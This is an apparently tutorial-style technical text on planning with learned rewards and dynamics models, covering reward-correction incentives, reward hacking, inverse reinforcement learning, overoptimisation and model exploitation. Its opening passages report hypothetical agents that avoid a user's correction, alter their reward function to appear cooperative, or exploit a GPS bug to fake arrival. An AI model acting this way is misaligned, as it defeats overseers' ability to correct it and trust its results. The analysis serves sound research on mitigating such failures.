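An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function avoids the user because a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it will always act on its current reward function, so it has no reason to prevent a correction. MPPI plans this way, since it scores complete action sequences with the current r̂ and doesn't simulate its own later replanning. But such an agent also has no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidents.

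Even for agents that ignore changes, the result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores states of the world rather than itself. The first assumption fails if other people or machines can inspect r̂, because the agent might then change r̂ to convince them that it will cooperate.

The argument also doesn't cover tampering with the inputs to r̂. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 paper, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without moving. If r̂ depends on the reported position, the current r̂ already gives this false arrival a high score, so planning with it makes the car exploit the bug.

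*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) states that none of this early work tested the idea in practice. The paper's agent learns r̂ and its Q-values from observed rewards, some of which are faulty. When an observed reward differs enough from r̂'s prediction, the agent trains two copies of its policy, one with the new experience and one without. It simulates both, scores them with its current r̂ and Q-values, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

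The experiments covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. Ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The method needed some initial experience without any exploits, and it did no better than the ordinary learner in the one gridworld where the researchers removed this initial training. All but one of the tasks used only the true dynamics for the simulations, so the results provide little evidence about planning in a learned model.

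In one gridworld with input tampering, the agent waters tomatoes, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method worked there only because the researchers supplied a dynamics model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

Opryshko and colleagues also trained an agent on a fixed r̂ without checking new experience. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where r̂ contained errors, which keeping r̂ fixed does not correct. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while the true performance collapsed.

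### Few comparisons and unfamiliar inputs

Small differences in reward take many comparisons to detect. Suppose people compare the left corridor's first door, worth 1.0, with a door on the right, worth 0.9, and their answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. They choose the better door only 52.5% of the time. After 100 comparisons, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2, twice the true difference, so r̂ ranks the two doors in the wrong order about 31% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the true difference takes about 1,600 comparisons. For the first door and the empty one, which differ by 1.0, about 20 comparisons are enough.

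A reward model doesn't need this many labels for every pair of states, because it generalises from similar pairs. Leike and colleagues point out that with unlimited data of the right kind, even a lookup table could hold the correct reward. With a realistic number of labels, accuracy depends on how well the model generalises.

Generalisation is least reliable on inputs unlike those in the training data. Many neural networks are piecewise linear and continue in a straight line beyond their data, so the predicted reward can rise or fall without limit. Suppose all the labelled clips show a car driving at up to 50 km/h, and r̂ has learned to add 0.1 for each extra km/h. It may then score the car 15 points higher at 200 km/h than at 50.

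Leike and colleagues reproduce other researchers' comparison of learned rewards with game scores in nine Atari games. The two were well aligned in games such as Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In a related experiment, the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's learned reward kept rising while its game score plummeted. Further human feedback during training could have corrected the errors that the agent exploited.

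### Inferring rewards from human choices

Engineers can also infer a reward from what people do, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. If they assume that people always act optimally, behaviour reveals very little about the reward. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Optimal choices also don't show whether the chosen action was slightly or much better than the alternatives.

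*Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, instead assumes that people choose by a softmax, so they make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. We can then infer how large the differences in reward are from how often people make each choice. The Bradley-Terry model makes the same assumption about comparisons.

In the simplest case, the method adjusts r̂ to make the observed paths as probable as possible under the path formula, exp(return/τ). Suppose a person in the two-corridor example follows the soft policy at τ = 0.5, and r̂ starts at zero for every door. The model then assigns each of the four paths a probability of 25%, but the person opens the left corridor's first door 36% of the time and the empty door 5%. Training therefore raises r̂ for the first door and lowers it for the empty one, in proportion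 to these differences, until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

### Why the same choices fit many rewards

Matching the frequencies doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards explain a given softmax policy. Under the soft policy, Q(s, a) equals V(s) + τ ln π(a|s). It also equals the reward plus γ times the expected soft value of the next state s′, so

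r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

Observing the person gives π but not V, and Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function of the state. For any V, the formula defines a reward r such that r + γ E[V(s′)] equals V + τ ln π for each action. If we divide by τ, exponentiate and sum over actions, we get exp(V/τ), because the action probabilities sum to 1. V therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the soft value, and the softmax gives back the observed policy π.

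Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because its probabilities sum to 1, so n values remain free.

The two-corridor example has γ = 1, but the formula still works because every path ends, with V fixed at zero there. The simplest choice is to make V zero everywhere else too. The inferred reward is then 0.5 × ln π:

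| Choice | Probability | True reward | Inferred reward with V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.41 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Turn right | 0.59 | 0 | −0.26 |
| Left corridor, first door | 0.88 | 1.0 | −0.06 |
| Left corridor, second door | 0.12 | 0 | −1.06 |
| Right corridor, either door | 0.50 | 0.9 | −0.35 |

The inferred return of every path is 1.51 below the true return, so both rewards produce the same behaviour. Now suppose someone locks both doors on the right, so a robot that turns right gets stuck and earns nothing. Under the inferred reward, turning right scores −0.26, while the best path on the left scores −0.51. A greedy planner therefore turns right and earns 0 instead of the 1.0 it would earn on the left.

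The inferred reward fails because it includes the appeal of the right-hand doors in the reward for the turn itself. With V = 0, the formula describes a myopic person, who chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues say that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly make this assumption.

The term V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] is a form of *potential shaping*, which changes rewards without changing the optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same ambiguity exists in tasks with continuous states and actions and a fixed number of steps. If the dynamics stay the same, choices determine the reward only up to such shaping terms, except for steps that never occur.

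Observing the person in a different environment can resolve the ambiguity. With the doors on the right locked, a person with the true reward would turn left 89% of the time, while the inferred reward predicts 41%. Cao and colleagues prove that observing a person under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result to combine observations of several people. This works only if the two environments differ in the right way and the reward is the same in both.

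This ambiguity matters especially for planning. A reward that reproduces someone's behaviour may be good enough to imitate them in the same environment, but an important reason to learn the reward separately from the dynamics is to reuse it when the dynamics change.

### Wrong models of human choice

The τ in the formula is the person's temperature, and engineers usually have to assume a value for it. The person in the example opens the left corridor's first door 7.4 times as often as the empty one, so the inferred difference in reward is τ × ln 7.4 = 2τ. The correct temperature of 0.5 gives a difference of 1.0, but engineers who assume a temperature of 1 infer 2.0.

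Doubled rewards make a softmax planner's choices sharper, but a wrong scale does more harm when engineers add the learned reward to a penalty they know from another source. Suppose the first door jams, and forcing it open uses energy worth 1.5, while opening the empty door uses none. The planner favors forcing the first door because the inferred difference in reward is 2.0, even though the true difference of 1.0 is less than the energy penalty.

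Assuming that a noisy person is optimal means assuming a temperature of zero. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, measured the resulting loss of reward with simulated people in random 14-by-14 gridworlds. They inferred a reward from each person's behaviour, planned optimally with it, and compared the true reward the plan earned with the maximum possible.

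| Simulated person | Inference assumes optimal choices | Inference assumes softmax choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses by a softmax | 8.5% | 90.7% |
| Chooses optimally | 87.3% | 73.9% |

The inference method that assumes optimality treats every mistake as a deliberate choice. Shah and colleagues approximated the person's planning with a neural network, but the approximation doesn't explain the 8.5% result, because an almost exact planner gave 8.7%. The second row shows that the softmax assumption also makes results worse when it is wrong.

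People also make systematic mistakes, which a softmax can't represent. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a model that allows only random errors can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

Learning people's biases from data doesn't solve this problem on its own. If the model allows any relationship between rewards and behaviour, every reward can explain every action. For example, someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions, such as knowing the true reward in some of the tasks. Averaged over all their simulated people, learning the biases this way earned 89.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 79.7%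 for always assuming a softmax. But the neural planner this required also introduced errors. When the simulated person was optimal, it reached 86.9%, while an exact model of that person reached 98.1%.

*Human irrationality* (2021) also finds that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harms reward inference more than the irrationality itself does. When the inference used the correct model of a person's biases, some biases made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Always assuming a softmax at τ = 0.1 reduced accuracy far more than any correctly modeled bias did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward and never considers a better one further away. Assuming a softmax leads to the wrong inference that the nearby reward is almost as good.

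Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in a model of human choice can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if an adversary chooses the error. Under further assumptions that they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Improving the model should then improve the reward, but the adversarial result means that this isn't guaranteed without further assumptions.

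### How planning amplifies the errors

Errors in r̂ add up along a trajectory. If r̂ is wrong by at most ε at each step, the predicted return is wrong by at most ε times the effective horizon. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 5. Independent random errors mostly cancel out. If they have a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, the standard deviation of the error in the return is only 0.35. Small systematic errors can therefore distort the predicted return more than larger random ones.

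Even a constant error can change behaviour. Comparisons of equally long clips do not determine the zero point of r̂, so r̂ may be 0.05 too high at every step. This has no effect when all trajectories are equally long. But if the robot in the two-corridor example can drive in circles before opening a door, 20 extra steps add 1.0 to its score, as much as the best door is worth.

Planning also favors actions whose rewards r̂ overestimates. Suppose r̂ gives the empty door a score of 1.1 instead of 0 and is right about the other three. A greedy robot opens the empty door and gets nothing. If r̂ instead gives that door −1.1, an error of the same size, the robot still opens the best door and gets 1.0. Underestimating the best door would reduce the robot's reward by only 0.1, because it would choose a door on the right instead.

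The more plans a planner compares, the more it overrates the one it chooses. Suppose n plans are equally good, and each plan's score has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is then too high on average, even though each plan's score is correct on average. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all n are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. The mean of this distribution is the average error of the highest score, which is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

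Searching can still find a good plan even when the learned reward overrates the one chosen. Suppose the true returns also vary between plans, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is then real. With 100 plans, the chosen plan has an average estimated return of 3.55 and an average true return of 1.77, compared with 0 for a plan picked at random.

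Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that, in addition to the Gaussian errors, r̂ overrates one plan in 1,000 by 10 points, regardless of its true return. If the batch contains such a plan, the planner almost always chooses it.

| Plans compared | Chance that the batch contains a large error | True return, Gaussian errors only | True return with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
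| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.97 |

With Gaussian errors alone, comparing more plans keeps improving the true return. When the rare large errors are included, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the learned score but lowers the true return, which is called *reward overoptimisation*. The calculation assumes errors in different plans are independent. In practice, similar plans share many errors, so 1,000 small variations on one plan are less likely to include a rare large error than 1,000 unrelated plans.

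A softmax planner inflates its estimated values less, because it doesn't rely entirely on the highest score. With a uniform reference policy over n plans, its soft value is

V = τ ln[average of exp(Q/τ) over the plans]

Suppose each plan's score has a Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The error multiplies exp(Q/τ) by exp(error/τ), whose mean is exp(σ²/(2τ²)). Because the logarithm is concave, the average of the logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The errors therefore raise the soft value on average by at most

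τ × σ²/(2τ²) = σ²/(2τ)

This holds even if the plans differ in quality or share some of their errors. Replacing the reference policy with an entropy bonus adds τ ln n to the soft value with or without the errors, so the limit is the same.

If all the plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the inflation also can't exceed the average error of the highest score. The table gives the lower of the two limits for σ = 1:

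| Temperature τ | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

At a temperature of 0.5 or higher, the limit is the same for 10 plans as for 1,000. As the temperature falls, the soft value approaches the highest score, and the number of plans matters more. The plans that the softmax selects can have an average error of up to σ²/τ. This is twice the limit for the soft value, because the soft value subtracts the KL penalty for favouring those plans.

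In multi-step planning, an inflated soft value at one step raises the Q-values at the step before, where new errors add to the inflation. If errors at different steps are independent, the total inflation is at most σ²/(2τ) times the effective horizon. With σ = 0.1, τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.1 per step and 10 in total.

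## How do errors in the dynamics model and the reward model combine?

A planner with a learned dynamics model applies r̂ to states that the dynamics model generates, some of which can't occur in the real environment. The training data for r̂ contain no comparisons of clips showing these impossible states, so r̂ can be exactly right about every real state and still mislead the planner.

Suppose that in the two-corridor example r̂ gives all four doors their true rewards. The dynamics model's only mistake is to predict, with probability 0.1, that opening the empty door will produce a garbled image of a door that doesn't exist. If r̂ scores this image at 12, the empty door has a predicted value of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so a greedy robot opens it and earns nothing. With correct dynamics, or with any score below 10 for the garbled image, the robot would open the best door and earn 1.0.

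### A game in which the correct reward function fails

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem in a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot, and earns 20 points for hitting the middle of a target or 10 for hitting it elsewhere. The explosion on the screen shows which kind of hit it was.

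The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small window of pixels around it. In one version of the experiment, the window is 7 by 5 pixels, which is too small to include the approaching bullet when the model predicts some parts of the target. The model then produces a misshapen explosion that never appears in the real game.

For planning, the most useful reward for this misshapen explosion is 20, since it represents a hit in the middle. But the rules of the game don't cover it, so a reward function could give it any score and still be correct on every screen that can occur in the real game. Talvitie's "perfect" reward function checks for the proper explosions and gives 0 if it finds none. In the simulation, the agent therefore loses a point for shooting and gains nothing for hitting the target.

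Talvitie compared this function with two learned reward functions, one trained on real screens and the other on imagined screens. The imagined screens came from running the game and the model side by side from the same state with the same actions. Each was labelled with the reward that the real game gave at that step, so the second function could learn that the misshapen explosion is worth 20.

The planner tried each available action, followed it with 50 random continuations of 20 steps, and took the action with the highest average return. With the small window, it failed with the perfect reward function and did better, but still poorly, with the reward learned from real screens. With the reward learned from imagined screens, it performed about as well as a planner with perfect dynamics. This also required a dynamics model trained on its own earlier predictions, which kept the simulations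 stable.

In another version of the game, the middle of each target moves from side to side. The model predicts from the current screen alone, which doesn't show which way the middle is moving, so it makes errors in those few pixels that spread during the simulation. The three reward functions ranked in the same order as before.

When the dynamics model had trained on its own noisier output, the perfect reward function performed worse than the learned ones, even with a window large enough for perfect predictions. Slightly flawed simulations rarely contain the exact patterns that the perfect function rewards, while a learned function also gives some reward to similar patterns. Talvitie calls this a coincidence for the function learned from real screens, because nothing in its training encouraged it to reward similar patterns.

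Shooter is a small game that supplies a true reward at every step. If the rewards came from human judgments instead, people could judge the real clips, and engineers could attach those judgments to the imagined ones. The drawback is that a reward model trained this way fits the mistakes of one particular dynamics model, so engineers cannot replace either part without retraining the other. This weakens one of the main reasons for learning the two separately.

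Schneider, Belousov and colleagues (2022) ran into the same problem in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation*, with a robot arm that pushes a ball up a tilted table into a target zone. Their planner simulates 20 steps ahead using learned dynamics and a learned reward. After a few steps, the predicted states often took on extreme values, and a few such simulations with high predicted returns were enough to steer the planner away from a good plan.

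The reward model's scores on these predicted states could be arbitrarily wrong. Schneider and colleagues found that this noticeably hurt the planner, though less than the growing errors in the states did. To address this, they trained the reward model on predicted states paired with real rewards, much as Talvitie did. They did so in all their experiments, so the results don't show how much this training contributed.

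### How fast the errors grow with the horizon

Errors in r̂ of at most ε per step add up to at most εh, where h is the effective horizon. An error in the dynamics model can have a larger effect, because one wrong state usually leads to more wrong states.

For a given state and action, the total variation distance between the model and the environment is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of next states. The *transition error* δ is the highest value of this distance over all states and actions.

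Now run the model and the environment side by side with the same policy. If δ = 0.01, their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state at least 99% of the time. After t steps they are still in the same state with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Until they separate, they earn the same rewards. After that, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, provided that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is roughly tδ for small t. Adding up these differences with discounting gives

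error in the return ≤ h(h − 1)δ / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

This result is a form of the *simulation lemma*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the original lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002) and this version, the tightest, to Lobel and Parr (2024). When hδ is small, the bound is close to h²δ, so making the horizon ten times longer makes the bound about a hundred times larger.

| Effective horizon | Reward error of 0.01 | Transition error of 0.001 | Transition error of 0.01 |
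|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 909 |

The error grows more slowly once hδ is no longer small, because it can't exceed h, the highest possible return. A planner that picks the policy with the highest predicted return can get a return below the best policy's by up to twice the error in the table, since it may overestimate the return of the policy it picks and underestimate that of the best one.

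When both models are wrong, the errors partly multiply. Start with a policy's true return. Scoring it with r̂ instead of r changes the return by at most εh, where ε is the largest error of r̂ in real states. Replacing the environment with the dynamics model changes the return again, by at most the simulation lemma's bound times M, the difference between the highest and lowest scores that r̂ can give:

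error in the return ≤ εh + M × h(h − 1)δ / [1 + (h − 1)δ]

M has to include the scores that r̂ gives to impossible states. With h = 10 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.93 if M = 1. If r̂ extrapolates to scores as high as 15 in imagined states, the bound rises to 12.5, more than the highest return possible in the real environment. Testing r̂ on real clips measures ε but doesn't show how large M is.

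Talvitie proves a bound of this kind for deterministic environments and points out that it is too pessimistic. It treats every wrong state as if it had the worst possible reward, although the misshapen explosion does no harm once r̂ scores it at 20. A second bound therefore compares only the rewards, step by step:

error in the return ≤ sum over t of γᵗ × average of |r(real state, action) − r̂(imagined state, action)|

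This bound has no separate term for wrong states, and Talvitie proves that it is at least as tight as the corresponding bound with separate terms. The bound requires deterministic dynamics and simulated actions that don't depend on the current state. If outcomes were random, even a perfect model could end up in a different state from the game by chance. Talvitie notes that the lowest reward error might come from a dynamics model that is unrelated to the real environment. MuZero's model is partly like this, since its hidden states don't have to match anything real.

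### When errors shrink or grow on their own

In robotics, total variation distance can be large even when the model's error is small. If the true next position is 1.000 metres and the model predicts 1.001 metres with certainty, the distance is 1, its maximum, although the prediction is off by only 1 millimetre. A bound that uses the distance between the predicted and true states is more useful here.

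*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives such a bound for environments made of linked parts, such as software tools that depend on one another. The reward-error part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. The dynamics part depends on a growth factor ρ, which limits how much an existing error can grow from one step to the next. The table shows how much the formula multiplies a one-step error without discounting, leaving out constants.

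| Steps | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.2 | Reward error, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 45 | 80 | 10 |
| 20 | 36 | 190 | 833 | 20 |
| 40 | 76 | 780 | 36,500 | 40 |

Total error grows quadratically only when old errors neither shrink nor grow. If errors halve at each step, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the total grows linearly. If they grow by 20% per step, as when a pole tips over, the total grows exponentially. With γ = 0.9, exponential growth requires errors to grow by more than 11% per step, because discounting offsets slower growth.

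Song and Cai's experiments show how loose such bounds can be. They trained six kinds of model on simulated 50-part networks with seven layouts. For a simple chain, the estimated bound allowed errors to grow by a factor of 8.7 per step, yet the measured error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. Across all layouts, five of the six kinds of model had a lower median error 32 steps ahead than one step ahead. However, some runs diverged, and the loss from bad plans was much larger at 32 steps than at one.

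The simulated networks tended to return to similar states, so small disturbances died out. They provide little evidence about a walking robot, which can fall because of a small error in the angle of a foot.

### When the model reverses the ranking of two policies

A planner can tolerate large errors in its predicted returns if they don't change which policy looks better. If the model overrates every policy by 50 points, the planner still makes the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines *model exploitation* by rankings. A dynamics model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

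J(π) > J(π′) in the real environment, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

where J is the expected return and both comparisons use the same reward function. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined *reward hacking* in the same way, with two reward functions in one environment instead of two dynamics models.

Suppose the learned model of the two corridors predicts that a robot turning left gets stuck 15% of the time and earns nothing, when in fact it never gets stuck. The best path on the left then has a predicted return of 0.85 instead of its true return of 1.0, so it ranks below the 0.9 on the right.

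With a predicted risk of only 5%, the best path on the left has a predicted return of 0.95 and still ranks first. The model now ranks all four paths correctly. But a robot can also follow a policy that chooses at random. Suppose it always goes left and opens the first door 92% of the time. Its true return is 0.92, which is better than going right, but its predicted return is 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, which is worse. So the model still ranks this policy and going right in the wrong order.

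The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable. Its theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions and to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*. Such a set includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy close enough to it. On such a set, exploitation is impossible only if the dynamics model ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or if all the policies tie in the model or in the environment.

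The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If the direction of change that raises the true return fastest differs from the one that raises the predicted return fastest, some small change raises the true return and lowers the predicted one. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The remaining possibility is that the two directions agree at every policy in the open subset. Because a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the model must rank every pair of policies correctly.

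The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies doesn't help. The two policies in the example, with true returns of 0.92 and 0.9, are both within 0.1 of the best. The theorem also covers policies that are almost deterministic.

### How model exploitation relates to reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the same theorem for reward functions. A learned reward that isn't equivalent to the true one can therefore be hacked on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless all the policies have equal value under one of the two rewards.

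Every case of model exploitation yields a case of reward hacking. If the dynamics model ranks two policies in the wrong order, we can construct a reward function that ranks them in the same wrong order in the real environment. This function rewards each state-action pair according to how much more often the worse policy visits it than the better one does.

Some errors in the reward model can't be reproduced by any error in the dynamics model. Suppose the true reward function gives a reward of 1 for pressing a red button and 0 for pressing a blue one, whatever the state, and the learned reward model swaps the two values. A planner that uses the learned rewards will prefer the blue button. A planner that uses the true rewards will rate always pressing red above always pressing blue, however wrong its dynamics model is, because the rewards don't depend on the state.

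Planners often compare a short list of plans rather than a continuous range of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for finite lists, a reward function can differ from the true one without reversing any ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their theorem needs.

For example, suppose r̂ gives 1 to the best of the four doors and 0 to the other three. The doors on the right then get the same learned reward as the empty door, but no two paths have their ranking reversed. A reversal is possible once the robot can choose at random. Going left and opening either door with equal probability has a true and learned return of 0.5, while going right has a true return of 0.9 and a learned return of 0.

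The paper finds no similar guarantee for dynamics models. Its counterexample consists of three policies that every possible dynamics model ranks in the same, correct order. No model can differ from the real environment in its ranking without reversing a pair of policies, but only because no model can differ in its ranking at all. The example therefore doesn't show that short lists of plans are dangerous. The simulation lemma gives a simple sufficient condition for a model to rank such a list correctly, which is that the error in every plan's return is less than half the smallest gap between two plans' true returns.

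### Does a softmax policy escape the theorem?

At any fixed temperature τ, the softmax policies over all possible Q-functions are exactly the policies that give every action a positive probability. Every softmax policy does so, and any such policy π is the softmax of Q(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s), because exp(Q/τ) then equals π. This set of policies is open, so the theorem applies to it. Choosing actions at random doesn't avoid exploitation, and the example with the 5% risk shows that it can create reversals that deterministic policies don't have.

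Changing only the temperature, with the Q-function fixed, produces a curve of policies from the greedy policy to the uniform one. When policies can vary in two or more dimensions, a curve contains no open subset, so the theorem does not apply. The model may or may not reverse the ranking of two policies on the curve.

Both outcomes occur in the two corridors. Take a softmax over the ordinary Q-values from the learned model. If the model predicts a 5% risk of getting stuck on the left, the true and predicted returns both fall steadily as the temperature rises, so there is no reversal. If it predicts a 15% risk, the result is different:

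| Temperature | Probability of going left | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.881 | 0.938 |

The greedy robot always goes right because of the model's mistake. At τ = 0.1, it sometimes goes left, which raises the true return but lowers the predicted one. An engineer who tuned the temperature using the learned model would therefore choose the greedy policy over τ = 0.1, despite its lower true return.

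### The safe horizon

The theorem covers reversals of any size, and many of them are too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore also considers a tolerance c. A reversal then counts only if one policy's return is higher by more than c in the real environment and the other's is higher by more than c in the model. This requires the errors in the two predicted returns to add up to more than 2c. If the simulation lemma limits each error to c, no such reversal can exist.

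Solving for the horizon at which the lemma's bound equals c gives the *safe horizon*:

H = [1 + c + √((1 − c)² + 4c/δ)] / 2

This formula assumes rewards between 0 and 1. No set of policies contains a reversal larger than c as long as the effective horizon is at most H. For c = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ:

| Transition error | Safe horizon at tolerance 1 | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
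| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 32.6 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Reducing the transition error tenfold extends the safe horizon only about threefold. An agent with γ = 0.99, a common setting, needs a transition error of about 0.0001.

These numbers look less severe if the tolerance grows with the length of the task. A loss of 1 is 9% of the highest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If engineers accept reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ). That is 12 for an error of 0.01 and 112 for an error of 0.001, so the safe horizon grows almost in inverse proportion to the error.

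The bound is tight because some environment reaches it exactly. In the paper's example, the agent earns 1 per step until it reaches a dead end, where it earns nothing forever. One of its two actions is safe, the other leads to the dead end with probability δ, and the model swaps them. Much longer horizons may be safe in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes.

The main practical difficulty is that δ is the largest error over all states and actions. Engineers can measure a model's average error on recorded data, but a single badly predicted collision can bring δ close to 1. The safe horizon at tolerance 1 is then 2, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

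### Gaps between predicted and obtained reward

Lutter and colleagues tested planning on five simulated bodies, using each task's own reward, and compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it then obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but often did when it used learned dynamics. For the humanoid, it overestimated the reward at nearly every time step, because it found action sequences that made the simulated body float in mid-air.

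In the other four tasks the most common gap was zero, but large overestimates still occurred, especially where two moving bodies touch. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the planner often planned to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. When Lutter and colleagues simulated action sequences without planning, the learned model predicted collisions between the ball and the cup correctly. The predicted ball passed through the cup only under actions found by the planner, which selects actions with high predicted returns and therefore tends to select those where model errors raise the prediction.

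A model's average prediction error was also a poor guide to how well it worked for planning. Lutter and colleagues trained some models to predict many steps ahead instead of one. As they increased the number of steps, the prediction error on test data kept falling, but in two of the tasks the reward eventually fell too. In the ball-and-cup task, planning earned a high reward only with models that used a coarse time step, although their prediction error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. Planning didn't require an exact prediction of how the ball would bounce, as long as the ball couldn't pass through the cup in the model.

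## When does a higher temperature protect against reward errors?

A higher temperature protects against a faulty reward when the plans with the highest r̂ are worse than the plans the agent would otherwise choose. Raising τ then moves probability back to better plans. If the errors in r̂ are only noise, the plans with the highest r̂ are still better than average, so raising τ lowers return, just as it does when the reward is correct.

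Suppose that, in the two-corridor example, r̂ gives the left corridor's empty door a score of 1.5 instead of 0. The other three scores and the dynamics model are correct.

| Temperature τ | Probability of opening the empty door | Learned return | True return | True return if r̂ were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 0.011 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.462 | 0.892 |
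| 1 | 0.37 | 1.14 | 0.590 | 0.827 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each increase in temperature raises the true return, but low temperatures give almost no protection. At τ = 0.1, the faulty door's lead of 0.5 over the best door is five times the temperature, so the robot opens the faulty door exp(5) ≈ 148 times as often as the best door. Even a robot that chooses completely at random earns 0.70, less than the 0.9 it would get by always going right. A higher temperature makes the robot rely less on all four scores, including the three that are correct.

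### The covariance rule

A general rule shows when lowering the temperature τ helps. It applies to any policy that gives each path a probability proportional to ρ(path) × exp(r̂(path)/τ), where ρ is a reference policy and r̂(path) is the path's learned return. The soft policy has this form when the dynamics are deterministic and γ is 1.

If 1/τ rises slightly, the logarithm of each path's probability changes at a rate equal to its learned return minus the average learned return. Paths with above-average learned returns become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying each change in probability by the path's true return and adding up gives

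rate of change of the true return = average of (r × r̂) − (average of r) × (average of r̂)

The right-hand side is the *covariance* of the true and learned returns under the current policy. It is positive if paths with high learned returns also tend to have high true returns. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the true return when the covariance is positive and decreases it when the covariance is negative.

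In the example, the uniform policy has an average true return of 0.7 and an average learned return of 1.075. The average product of the two returns is 0.655, so their covariance is 0.655 − 0.7525 = −0.0975. By the rule, cooling from an infinite temperature to τ = 10, which raises 1/τ by 0.1, should lower the average true return by about 0.0098, and the exact loss is 0.0099. The covariance is negative at every temperature in this example, so cooling always lowers the average true return.

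The same rule, applied to the learned return, gives the variance of r̂, which is never negative. The learned return therefore never falls as the policy cools, so engineers who monitor only this number can't tell when the true return is falling. They could estimate the covariance by asking people to score a sample of the current policy's plans, but the estimate would hold only near the current temperature, because cooling changes which plans the policy chooses.

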